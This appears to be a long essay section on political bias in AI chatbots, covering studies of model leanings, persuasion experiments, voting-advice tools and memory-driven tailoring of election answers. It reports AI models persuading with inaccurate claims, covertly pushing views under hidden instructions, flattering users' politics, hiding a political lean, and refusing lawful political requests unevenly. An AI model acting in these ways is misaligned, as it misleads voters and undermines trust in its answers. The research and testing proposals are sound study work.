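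Those models are now obsolete, but later studies have also found that individual answers are unstable while averages are fairly stable. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave several open models the 38 statements from the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice tool. All leaned left, and larger ones leaned further. One model answered "neutral" to 21 statements in German and to none in English. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on real parliamentary motions. Rephrasing the request sometimes changed a smaller model's vote, but the overall ideological pattern persisted under every rewording. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, found that prompting could change models' positions on some issues but not on others, such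 as the blockade of Qatar. In disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the user wrote in.

The most serious problem for disclosure is that the user's own politics can change the answer. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one experiment, paired questions differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Open-weight models, which anyone can download, supported opposite sides in 16.9% of pairs, and three closed commercial models did so in 4.2%. Among the commercial models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

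In another experiment, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues kept the question the same and added a description of the user. Answers moved towards the user's stated ideology in every model they could analyse. The gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives was 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. None of the commercial models they tested is its developer's strongest, so the size of the effect may differ in stronger models.

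It is therefore more accurate to say that a model has a tendency than an opinion. Across many questions, its answers fall on one side more often than the other, but a single answer also depends on the wording, the language and the person asking. A conservative who asks an assistant for its view and gets a somewhat conservative reply learns little about its usual slant and may trust it too much. A developer could disclose the tendency more reliably by publishing results from thousands of prompts, including the direction and size of any lean. This would resemble broadcasters' signposting and give users the warning Journell wants without the assistant having to give its view on the minimum wage.

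### Pressing for an answer

Developers' written rules mostly favour reticence. Anthropic, for example, wants its Claude models to avoid unsolicited political opinions (*Measuring political bias in Claude*, 2025). Such rules don't settle what a model should do when a user insists on hearing its opinion.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots on two political quizzes in late 2025. If a chatbot declined to choose an answer, the researchers repeated the instruction up to five times, and nearly all chose one after one or two reminders. Gemini refused throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than its predecessor, and when it did choose, it sometimes said the choice was arbitrary and reflected no political opinion. The chatbots were more reticent about parties than about policies. When asked to rate the Democrats and Republicans out of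 100, almost all declined or gave both parties 50.

Newer models still vary in how often they answer. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues supplied a user's biography with each question, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of prompts on the first attempt, while most of the open-weight models refused fewer than 1%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of prompts even after retries, and it failed to answer more often when the biography was conservative. Not answering can itself be partisan if it happens more often to one side's voters.

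### Reticence and honesty

Declining to give an opinion is not dishonest. Mr Ford opposed a ban on assault rifles, and he didn't deceive his students by telling them that the question was for them to decide. Claiming to have no view would have deceived them, and an assistant can make the same mistake. "I don't take sides on this" describes a policy and can be true whichever way the model leans. "I have no political opinions" may be defensible if an opinion requires a mind that holds it, but many users will take it to mean that the model's answers don't favour a side. The statement misleads those users if tests show that the answers do.

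Researchers could test Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanation that its choices were arbitrary by asking it the same question a hundred times, in balanced wordings, and counting the answers. If 90 were left-leaning, "arbitrary" would be a poor description, whether or not models have opinions.

Training can make this conflict worse. One character trait that Anthropic has used in training is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. A model could meet that goal by no longer favouring a side, or by dropping obvious signs, such as loaded terms and explicit verdicts, while still choosing better arguments for one side. In the second case, it would resemble Journell's civics teacher, whose preference showed in his lessons although fewer than half of his students could point to the signs. Honesty requires the developer to look for a remaining lean and to train the model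 not to deny one that tests have found, though it doesn't require the assistant to announce a verdict.

### A test of reticence

Testers could measure reticence with three rates. The first is the volunteering rate, which is how often an assistant makes a recommendation when asked only for information. Suppose testers take 200 questions that people on both sides accept as open and ask only for information on each, for example what a higher minimum wage would do. If six answers include a recommendation, the volunteering rate is 3%.

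The testers then ask for the assistant's opinion on each question and press up to five times, as Brookings did. If it gives one on 50 of the 200 questions, the yield rate is 25%. Yielding to a direct request is a milder fault than volunteering an opinion, and Kelly would not consider it a fault if the assistant gave the other side a fair hearing. But the testers should repeat the exercise with users who state their politics. A yield rate of 35% for liberals and 15% for conservatives would be a problem under any of the norms discussed here.

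The remaining measure is whether readers can infer a leaning from answers that state no opinion. Readers from both parties would guess which side the writer favours, without knowing that a model wrote the text. Since readers may tend to guess "left" or "right" regardless of the text, they should also judge control answers that a left-wing and a right-wing editor have agreed on. If they guess "left" for 65% of the assistant's answers and 50% of the controls, the assistant's answers are conveying a left-wing leaning.

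Some patterns are too faint for readers to see in one answer, so researchers also need indirect tasks. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) compares a model's answers to direct questions about politicians' social media posts with its open-ended replies to the same posts. *PoliticsBench* (2026) infers political values from how a model acts in a multi-turn role-play. An assistant with a low yield rate but a clear lean on these tasks would be worse than one that states its view, because its users would be exposed to the slant without warning.

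## When does informing people become overwhelming them?

Even without stating an opinion, an assistant can leave a voter far surer of one side than the evidence warrants. The prohibition on overwhelming covers this case because it protects the learner's judgement whether or not the teacher states a view. But Wehling never said where indoctrination begins, and a developer can't train a model to respect a limit that nobody has defined. Recent experiments on chatbots and political opinion make it possible to propose one.

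### Four ways to change a mind

Suppose the voter who asks about the minimum wage opposes a rise at the start of the conversation and supports it by the end. Her change of mind doesn't show whether the assistant overwhelmed her, because several things could have caused it.

| What changed her mind | Example | What a tester could look for |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The answer reports what past rises did to jobs and pay, including the findings that count against a rise. | Accurate claims, and a view that survives the best opposing case |
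| One-sided selection | Every fact is true, and every fact concerns cleaners' pay. | Major arguments that the answer leaves out |
| Exploited emotion or trust | The answer implies that only heartless people oppose a rise, or that a neutral machine has settled the matter. | Loaded appeals and unearned claims to authority |
| Sheer quantity | The assistant makes 25 claims in nine minutes, too fast for her to check them. | Claims per conversation, and how many she can explain afterwards |

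Only good reasons leave a person's judgement intact. Minssen's list of forbidden means includes truncated facts and emotional appeals but not the number of claims, perhaps because a teacher can make only so many in one lesson. Wehling's verb, which suggests an ambush, better describes overwhelming someone with too many claims.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In them, 76,977 UK adults rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Most talked with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them of an assigned position, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and typically moved people by about 9 points. A March 2025 version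 of GPT-4o moved them by nearly 12. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

The researchers also compared strategies. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two methods from the psychology of persuasion did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. When told to use facts, the March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per nine-minute conversation, or about one every twenty seconds.

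Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues studied elections, where many people have already made up their minds, and published their results in Nature in December 2025. A few months before the 2024 US election, about 2,300 Americans rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale and explained their preference in writing. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, the researchers then fed those explanations to a chatbot. The version that argued for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, while the version that argued for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opponents of a candidate moved by about ten points. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, reports that about a third of the shift was still there weeks later. Here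 too, facts worked better than talk of a candidate's personality, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*

Two studies extend these results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found chatbots more persuasive than lay people, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. Typed conversation suits a system that can write a paragraph in seconds, though, so the result may not carry over to a classroom. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) studied 14,779 UK adults and found sizeable effects on behaviour, such as signing a real petition with their own name and email address.

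Facts may persuade people because more evidence is often a better reason to change one's mind, or because people give way when they can't check a claim every twenty seconds. The results on accuracy help distinguish these explanations.

### What happened to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues assessed 466,769 claims using a model that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, and found 81% of them accurate. Accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. The March version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts and in 78% when given other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points and about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

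False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, false claims did not add to persuasion beyond raising the total number of claims. They most likely appeared because a model asked for more and more facts runs short of accurate ones.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. If people had been weighing each claim, the less accurate conversations should have persuaded them less, and there is little sign that they did. The evidence is limited, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points, and a plausible falsehood can fool a careful listener. Still, people seem to have responded more to how much the chatbot said than to whether it was true, as one would expect if they couldn't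 keep up.

Inaccuracy can also favour one side. Lin and colleagues told their chatbots to be truthful, yet in all three countries those arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims. A voter who heard from both sides' chatbots would have had better information about one candidate than the other.

### Does knowing about the bias protect people?

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 American Democrats and Republicans talk to GPT-3.5, which had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor, divided a budget between four services, and could revise it after talking to the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who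 talked to the liberal version raised the share for education by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6.

Just over half of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, and the researchers found no sign that recognising it protected them. But the groups were small, and people who notice bias may differ from those who don't, or may have had more blatantly biased conversations. The researchers measured only immediate effects.

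*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) gives better evidence, from an experiment that randomly assigned a warning about bias. The 2,144 American participants each held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT argued for the economists' view. Among participants who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Others first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced the effect by 28%. They also wrote more and argued back more.

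A warning therefore helps somewhat, but most of the chatbot's influence remains. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in Lin and colleagues' study also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, yet their views still shifted. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning also made people less persuaded by a conversation that was correcting a mistake. If a developer published its model's measured political lean, users would probably likewise discount the model's good answers along with its bad ones.

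### Persuasion the user did not ask for

In all these experiments, researchers told at least some of the models to take a side. Most users never ask for that, but they could still encounter it if a company secretly instructed its assistant to promote a policy. Even without such an instruction, training could leave a model with a political lean that influences users' views.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters an assistant they had built and at least four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant followed secret instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group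 by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the gap. Four in ten people with the secretly instructed assistant never saw a mention of basic income, although the researchers had added features to the site to steer users towards economic topics. But even among people who did receive the assistant's arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose usual topics gave the assistant the most openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. The researchers suggest that a brief mention is a much weaker form of persuasion than a sustained argument. The sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Users also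 noticed a little, and were less willing to recommend the assistant. These results are reassuring about an assistant that slips politics into conversations about other things, but less so about the voter with the minimum-wage question, since she has started a long political conversation herself.

The evidence on whether models persuade people without being told to is mixed. The best-known example is Yujin Potter's experiment, reported in *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), in which voters moved towards Joe Biden although nobody had told the models to support him. However, Stray points out that the researchers had asked the models to include their "own subjective thoughts", which a reticent assistant would leave out.

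Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tested a setting closer to ordinary use in *The AI's Poker Face*. In their experiment, 616 people in Britain rated on an 11-point scale whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked about it aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while the rest only recorded their own views. With no assigned position, the model moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". When told to argue for that position, it moved them 0.96 points, and when told to argue that feminism had gone too far, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. Participants found the versions about equally persuasive, so asking them whether they felt pushed would not have revealed the difference in effect.

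In one of Fisher and colleagues' tasks, the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans left on two little-known topics. One was the Lacey Act, an American law against trade in illegally taken wildlife. But the experiment had no group that learned about the topics without a chatbot, and people who learn what the Lacey Act does may well support it for good reasons.

The strongest evidence against unrequested persuasion comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a model. Models told to argue one side moved attitudes by over ten percentage points more than models left to converse naturally. The models left to converse naturally had no detectable effect, and the researchers could rule out any shift large enough to count as meaningful under a threshold they had set in advance.

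So a lean in a model's answers doesn't reliably pass to its users. Frantzi and colleagues studied only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and they accept that good arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer. But a developer can't assume its own model is harmless, because training can accidentally give a model a habit of persuading people. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that further training on persuasive material about harmless topics can make a model more likely to persuade people about controversial ones without being asked.

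### Why zero influence is the wrong target

Training a model with a penalty for any change in a user's opinion, as a developer worried about persuasion might do, would discourage good arguments as well as bad ones. Stray's objection to a ban on shifting votes applies here too. If a voter opposes a higher minimum wage because she wrongly believes that the last rise doubled unemployment, an accurate answer would probably soften her opposition, and the model would be penalised for it.

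Stray compares this to an old problem in robotics. Engineers who want a robot to leave its surroundings alone might penalise it for every change to them, but then the robot will also try to stop people from changing anything. Similarly, if a developer measured opinions over a week, training could reward an assistant for talking a user out of something she had learned from a newspaper.

Stray's conclusion that such a model would lie is a little too strong. Refusing to answer also leaves opinions unchanged, and a model might learn to refuse before it learned to deceive, though that would not help the voter either. A developer could instead penalise only the average shift across all users, so that some people could move left as long as others moved right. This might work for disputes over values, but where the evidence favours one side, an honest answer should change the average too.

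So a shift in opinion alone is not evidence of a breach. Voters who moved towards Biden might have heard better arguments for him, or might never have heard the arguments against him. Stray borrows the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's phrase "the unforced force of the better argument" for the acceptable kind of influence. A usable rule has to distinguish that kind of influence from the others, and there are at least three ways to try.

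### Limiting the means

A developer could restrict the assistant's methods and ignore the outcome. The rules could forbid false claims and loaded appeals, cap the number of claims in each answer, and require the main opposing arguments. A grader can check all of these by reading the answer, so it is fairly easy to train an assistant to follow them.

But a ban on manipulative techniques would miss most of the problem. When Fisher and colleagues analysed the budget conversations, they found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the biased models and the neutral one. The models differed in emphasis, with the conservative one talking more about security and safety, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness and the economy. A ban on falsehoods would not be enough either. David Rand, a senior author on both the Science and the Nature studies, says in a release carried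 by The Good Men Project that arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

The rule requiring opposing arguments is therefore the most important, but it conflicts with the cap on claims. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) warns that an answer covering every reasonable view can overload the reader. An assistant could give the two or three strongest points on each side and offer more, so that the voter decides how much to read.

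### Requiring equal effects

A developer could instead require that the assistant be equally persuasive for both sides. Lin and colleagues' chatbots would fail this test, since the one for Harris moved opponents more than twice as far as the one for Trump. The model in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment would also fail, and the transcripts suggest that it was a weaker advocate for one side. It engaged with the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, but only 24% when it argued the opposite.

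Such a gap is a useful warning sign on open questions, where people who ask for a speech deserve equal help whatever their side. On questions of fact, requiring equal effects would be absurd, because an assistant would have to be as good at convincing people that tax cuts pay for themselves as that they don't. The rule also permits overwhelming people as long as the assistant does it equally for each side, so two equally manipulative speeches would pass.

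### Hearing the best opposing case

The remaining test is whether the user could have reached the same view after hearing the best case against it. This is closest to what Wehling meant by independent judgement. It allows the assistant to change minds, even many in the same direction, if people would keep their new views after hearing a good reply. It also covers selective information, emotional pressure and sheer volume without defining each one, because all three are less persuasive to someone who has heard a good reply.

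Nobody can observe what a particular voter would have concluded in a conversation she didn't have, but researchers can use the opinions of similar people who heard both sides as the benchmark.

### A before-and-after test

Researchers would choose policy questions that people on both sides accept as open, and leave out settled facts, on which a good answer should change mistaken opinions. Participants would rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers would then assign them at random to one of three groups:

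- The first group asks the assistant for information about the policy.
- The second spends the same time in a written chat with two skilled human advocates, one from each side, who answer questions and reply to each other.
- The third talks to the assistant about gardening, which shows how far ratings drift anyway.

Everyone then rates the policy again. The comparison group needs a conversation because reading influences people less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written.

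For each policy, the researchers subtract the gardening group's average change from the average change in each of the other two groups. The excess shift is the assistant group's result minus the advocates' result. In the invented results below, plus signs mean a move to the left and minus signs a move to the right.

| Policy (invented numbers) | After two advocates | After the assistant | Excess shift |
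|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the minimum wage | +2 | +8 | +6 |
| Capping rents | −4 | −1 | +3 |
| Admitting more refugees | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Building more prisons | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Average | −0.75 | +2.25 | +3 |

On rents, people who talked to the assistant moved slightly to the right, but people who heard both advocates moved further right. This suggests that the assistant left out or weakened part of the case against rent caps. Without that benchmark, a before-and-after comparison would have suggested a small right-wing influence instead.

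Suppose the testers announced in advance that a breach would be an average excess of more than 2 points in either direction, or an excess of more than 5 points on any one policy. This assistant exceeds both limits. If each group had 2,000 people per policy, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, the average excess of 3 points would be uncertain by about half a point either way. The whole test would need 24,000 people, less than a third of the number in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, though a real test should spread them over many more policies.

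The limit for single policies is necessary because an excess of 6 points to the left on wages and 6 points to the right on prisons would average to zero. The testers should also report supporters and opponents separately, because an assistant that flattered both groups could push them apart without changing the average.

The assistant's developer could object that the assistant made a good argument that the advocates missed. The testers can check this by showing both advocates the transcripts, letting them use or answer anything new, and rerunning the comparison. If good reasons caused the 6-point excess on the minimum wage, the better-prepared advocates would now change people's views too, and the gap would close. If the gap remained, the more likely causes would be what the assistant left out, how it framed the rest, how much it said, or how much people trusted it.

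The testers should also ask everyone again a month later, because part of the shift will probably have faded. But fading does not excuse a breach just before an election, because people may vote before the shift fades.

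## How can an assistant serve the user's own political interests?

To meet the learner-interest principle, an assistant would have to help the voter who asked about the minimum wage work out what she wants, tell her who makes the decision, and help her put her case to them. An assistant that left her with no idea what to do next would fail the principle, even if it passed the before-and-after test, kept its opinions to itself and presented every dispute fairly.

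### From a worry to a petition

People often tell an assistant what worries them without saying what they want done about it. In January 2025, Weinmann and Allen, in *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, asked six chatbots which party to vote for in Germany if one was "concerned about immigration". Someone who wants fewer migrants could ask that, and so could someone who wants Germany to treat them better, so the assistant can't know which party fits until it asks what the user means. Grok's answers often included questions to help users think about their preferences, and Copilot, when asked about climate change, said the choice depended on the user's preferences. But five of the twelve answers on climate change suggested the Greens or the SPD.

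Gemini refused every political question, and Weinmann and Allen rated its performance best. They argue that no information about voting procedures is better than misleading information. That argument makes sense for a postal-vote deadline, but a clarifying question contains few facts to get wrong. An assistant could ask the minimum-wage voter whether she would still support a rise if it cost some jobs, whether she is thinking of her own pay or other people's, and how much the issue matters to her compared with rents or schools.

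Next she needs to know who decides. In Britain, the Low Pay Commission invites evidence and then recommends minimum-wage rates to the government, so a café worker who describes her workplace to the commission may achieve more than one who writes to her MP. She could instead use a petition on Parliament's website. The government responds to petitions that get 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers debating those that get 100,000. An assistant has to get such details right. Of the four chatbots that answered Weinmann and Allen's questions about German voting procedures, the best two gave 2 false or misleading answers out of 30 and the worst gave 10. Newer models may well do better.

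She may then want help wording her petition. A petition is meant to be one-sided, and she has already chosen a side, so drafting it doesn't push her towards a view. The assistant should give equally good help to a café owner who opposes the rise, and to people with any other lawful cause. *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"* (Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, 2025) reports that models refuse fewer controversial requests than in 2024 but still block some lawful discussion, for example of abortion rights and transgender athletes. If such refusals fall mostly on one side, that side gets less help with its letters than its opponents do.

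### How the Wahl-O-Mat works

Voting advice is the most demanding case, because the assistant has to connect a user's interests with the programmes of several parties. Germany's bpb has offered a tool for this, the Wahl-O-Mat, before major elections since 2002. People used it 26 million times before the 2025 federal election, according to bpb's *Wahl-O-Mat zur Bundestagswahl 2025 übertrifft bisherigen Nutzungsrekord deutlich* (2025).

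The 2025 version had 38 statements, including one that proposed a statutory minimum wage of €15 by 2026. For each statement, the user agrees, disagrees, chooses "neutral" or skips it. She can give extra weight to statements that matter to her, and she chooses which parties to compare.

bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022) sets out the arithmetic. A party earns two points when its answer is the same as the user's, one point when only one of them is neutral, and none when they take opposite sides. Extra weight doubles the points, and skipped statements drop out. The result is the party's points as a percentage of the maximum.

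In the bpb's worked example, the user skips two statements and gives extra weight to seven, so the maximum score is 29 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 86 points. The leading party earns 54 points (62.8%) and the runner-up 49 (57.0%). The user can trace that gap to individual answers. She gave extra weight to the fifth statement, which she and the leading party reject and the runner-up supports. If she changed her mind about that statement, the runner-up would lead by 53 points to 50.

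The party positions are just as easy to trace. The bpb explains that the positions and the reasons for them come only from the parties, and that about 40 people, including political scientists, educators and young voters, take part in the editing. The parties answer a longer list of statements, from which the team picks the 38 that best reflect the debates between them. Marschall and Schrenk describe the tool as a broad source of information rather than a simple voting recommendation, though a ranked list of parties must look like a recommendation to many users.

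According to the bpb, about 90% of users surveyed say the tool's result matches their own position exactly or roughly. This is weak evidence of quality, since a tool that named each user's favourite party would do even better. The editors also choose the issues, so a voter can't tell the tool if they care mainly about something else. Jianlong Zhu, a doctoral researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, that users who don't understand a statement end up clicking at random. A chatbot could explain the statement or discuss an issue the editors left out.

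### Two AI tools in the 2025 campaign

Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE let German voters ask about party positions in their own words. Both tools search party manifestos for relevant passages and give them to a language model, which writes the answer. Their websites promised neutral or objective information.

Shortly before the election, Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025) compared the tools' answers with the positions the parties had given the Wahl-O-Mat (*A Cautionary Tale About “Neutrally” Informative AI Tools*). They asked each tool 380 questions, covering five parties' positions on all 38 statements in two wordings. One wording offered "neutral" as an option, and the other asked only whether the party agreed.

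Wahl.Chat's answer differed from the party's own in 25% of cases. Usually one answer was neutral and the other was not, but 21 of Wahl.Chat's 380 answers (5.53%) gave the opposite of the party's position. WAHLWEISE differed in 54% of cases, and its answers also depended heavily on the wording. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, it reported agreement or neutrality under the first wording and disagreement under the second.

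Some of these differences come from the test itself. Asking only whether a party agrees makes a wrong answer more likely when the party is neutral. The researchers also counted WAHLWEISE's refusals as neutral answers, and they couldn't reproduce all their results a few days later, particularly for Wahl.Chat.

Other errors are harder to excuse. The FDP had told the Wahl-O-Mat that new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels should remain legal. Wahl.Chat inferred the opposite from the party's general support for climate-friendly technology. Its founder, Michel Schimpf, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that the bot informs users when a party hasn't addressed a question, but here it guessed. Reversing one position can change a party's Wahl-O-Mat score by up to four points, and only five points separated the top two parties in the bpb's example.

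### General chatbots as voting advisers

Voters can also ask an ordinary chatbot which party to choose. In a Dutch survey reported by the University of Amsterdam (2025), 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to use AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

Before the Dutch general election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat. It gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and compared their advice with that of two established voting tools, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. The chatbots put the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). The PVV came first in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make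 “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

If the test covered all fifteen parties that won seats in 2023, an adviser that matched every profile to its party would have named these two about 13% of the time. The chatbots almost never ranked some parties first, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, even for profiles that exactly matched those parties' views.

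Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, suggested to Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a chatbot picks whichever party looks like a safe choice for the user's end of the political spectrum. But the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a fairly young party with less media coverage, so size and fame can't be the whole explanation.

The Danish results suggest that chatbots do not simply recommend the parties closest to their own answers. When Brandl's team had models answer a Danish candidate test themselves, they all came out at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, the University of Copenhagen reports. Yet Liberal Alliance, on the free-market right, was among the parties they recommended too often. The researchers could not see why a model chose a particular party, and they advised against using chatbots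 for voting advice.

The three models that Dormuth and colleagues tested agreed with Germany's AfD less than with any other party, on only 28% of the weighted statements. But Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found that a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, recommended the AfD too often. A model's advice therefore needs to be tested separately from its own opinions.

Atkinson and Saproza used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German election. Gemini received each person's position on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy, on scales from 1 to 11, and the importance of each issue to them, from 1 to 5. It had to name the party that each person should vote for. The researchers compared its choice with a transparent rule, under which the best party is the one with the lowest total of

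importance × |voter's position − party's position|

across the three issues, with party positions taken from a survey of experts. For example, a voter at 9 on immigration who gives it an importance of 5 adds 10 points to the total of a party at 7.

Gemini and the rule chose the same party for about 68% of people. Gemini's choice fitted people's views better than their actual vote in just over half of cases, and worse in about 12%. But Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of people, compared with 19% under the rule, and Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. Most mismatches were between parties on the same side of the left-right divide. Three issues are little to base a vote on, and it is unclear whether the files given to Gemini also included people's actual votes, which could have influenced its advice.

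The potential benefit was greatest for people who know least about politics. Following Gemini's advice would have improved the match by 43% more for people with the lowest political interest than for those with the highest. Traditional voting tools mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics.

### Newspapers advise voters too

The Dutch authority asked developers to stop people from using their chatbots for voting advice. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt object because they see no reason to hold chatbots to a stricter standard than the partisan newspapers Europeans regularly read, which urge readers to vote one way or another. They would rather have many models with different outlooks than an official definition of balance.

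But a newspaper gives all its readers the same endorsement and doesn't claim to base it on each reader's views. In the Dutch test, the chatbots received a voter's views and often named a party that didn't fit them. That is a mistake by the voter's own standard, and identifying it doesn't require an official definition of neutrality. More models would help only if they differed in ways users could see. These four chatbots came from four companies and still favoured the same two parties.

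The objection is stronger against the authority's remedy. If Atkinson and Saproza are right, a ban on advice would harm the least informed voters most. The learner-interest principle favours better advisers over a ban, though some advisers are too flawed to defend. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, AI voting aids recommended parties that were not standing. The creator of one, keus.nl, took it offline, according to a minister's answers in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026).

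### Serving interests without flattery

An assistant that serves a user's interests starts from what she wants. One that flatters her says what she would like to hear, or what people like her usually like to hear. For example, a voter who has always supported one party might most want a higher minimum wage, which that party opposes. An assistant serving her interests would point out the conflict, while a flattering one would find reasons why the party suited her anyway.

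Models' answers can change with cues about who is asking. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) found that answers about the election were sensitive to demographic descriptions. In *GermanPartiesQA* (2024), researchers gave models prompts that said either "I am" or "You are" a particular politician. Answers shifted about equally with both prompts, so the researchers called this personalisation rather than sycophancy, or flattery by a model. The distinction helps explain the behaviour, but the user gets a slanted answer either way.

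In those experiments, the researchers told the model whose perspective to consider, but assistants that remember earlier conversations can infer a user's politics. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested the effect of memory in people's own ChatGPT accounts. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, they recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent the same election questions through each account, twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored the slant of every answer from −3 (favouring the Democratic side) to +3 (favouring the Republican side), without knowing whether memory was on.

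The repeated questions matter because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user has changed. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone.

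This is a small effect from a preliminary analysis, and some of it may not be flattery. If ChatGPT remembers that a user runs a café, its answer about which candidate would help with her costs may reasonably change. But another question was about how tariffs had affected the country, and those facts don't depend on who is asking. The overall average doesn't show how much of the shift was useful tailoring. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that MIT researchers studying chatbots' election answers also considered it too early for firm conclusions about bias, though they warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

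The Wahl-O-Mat avoids this problem because it collects no personal data. Two people who give the same answers and weights get the same scores for each party, whatever their politics.

### Who does the judging?

Even well-matched advice can fail the learner-interest principle. A voter who is told only which party to vote for learns little she can use at the next election, and she cannot tell if the advice is wrong. Zhu rejects asking ChatGPT for the best party just before voting, but he thinks AI could help people learn about the political landscape.

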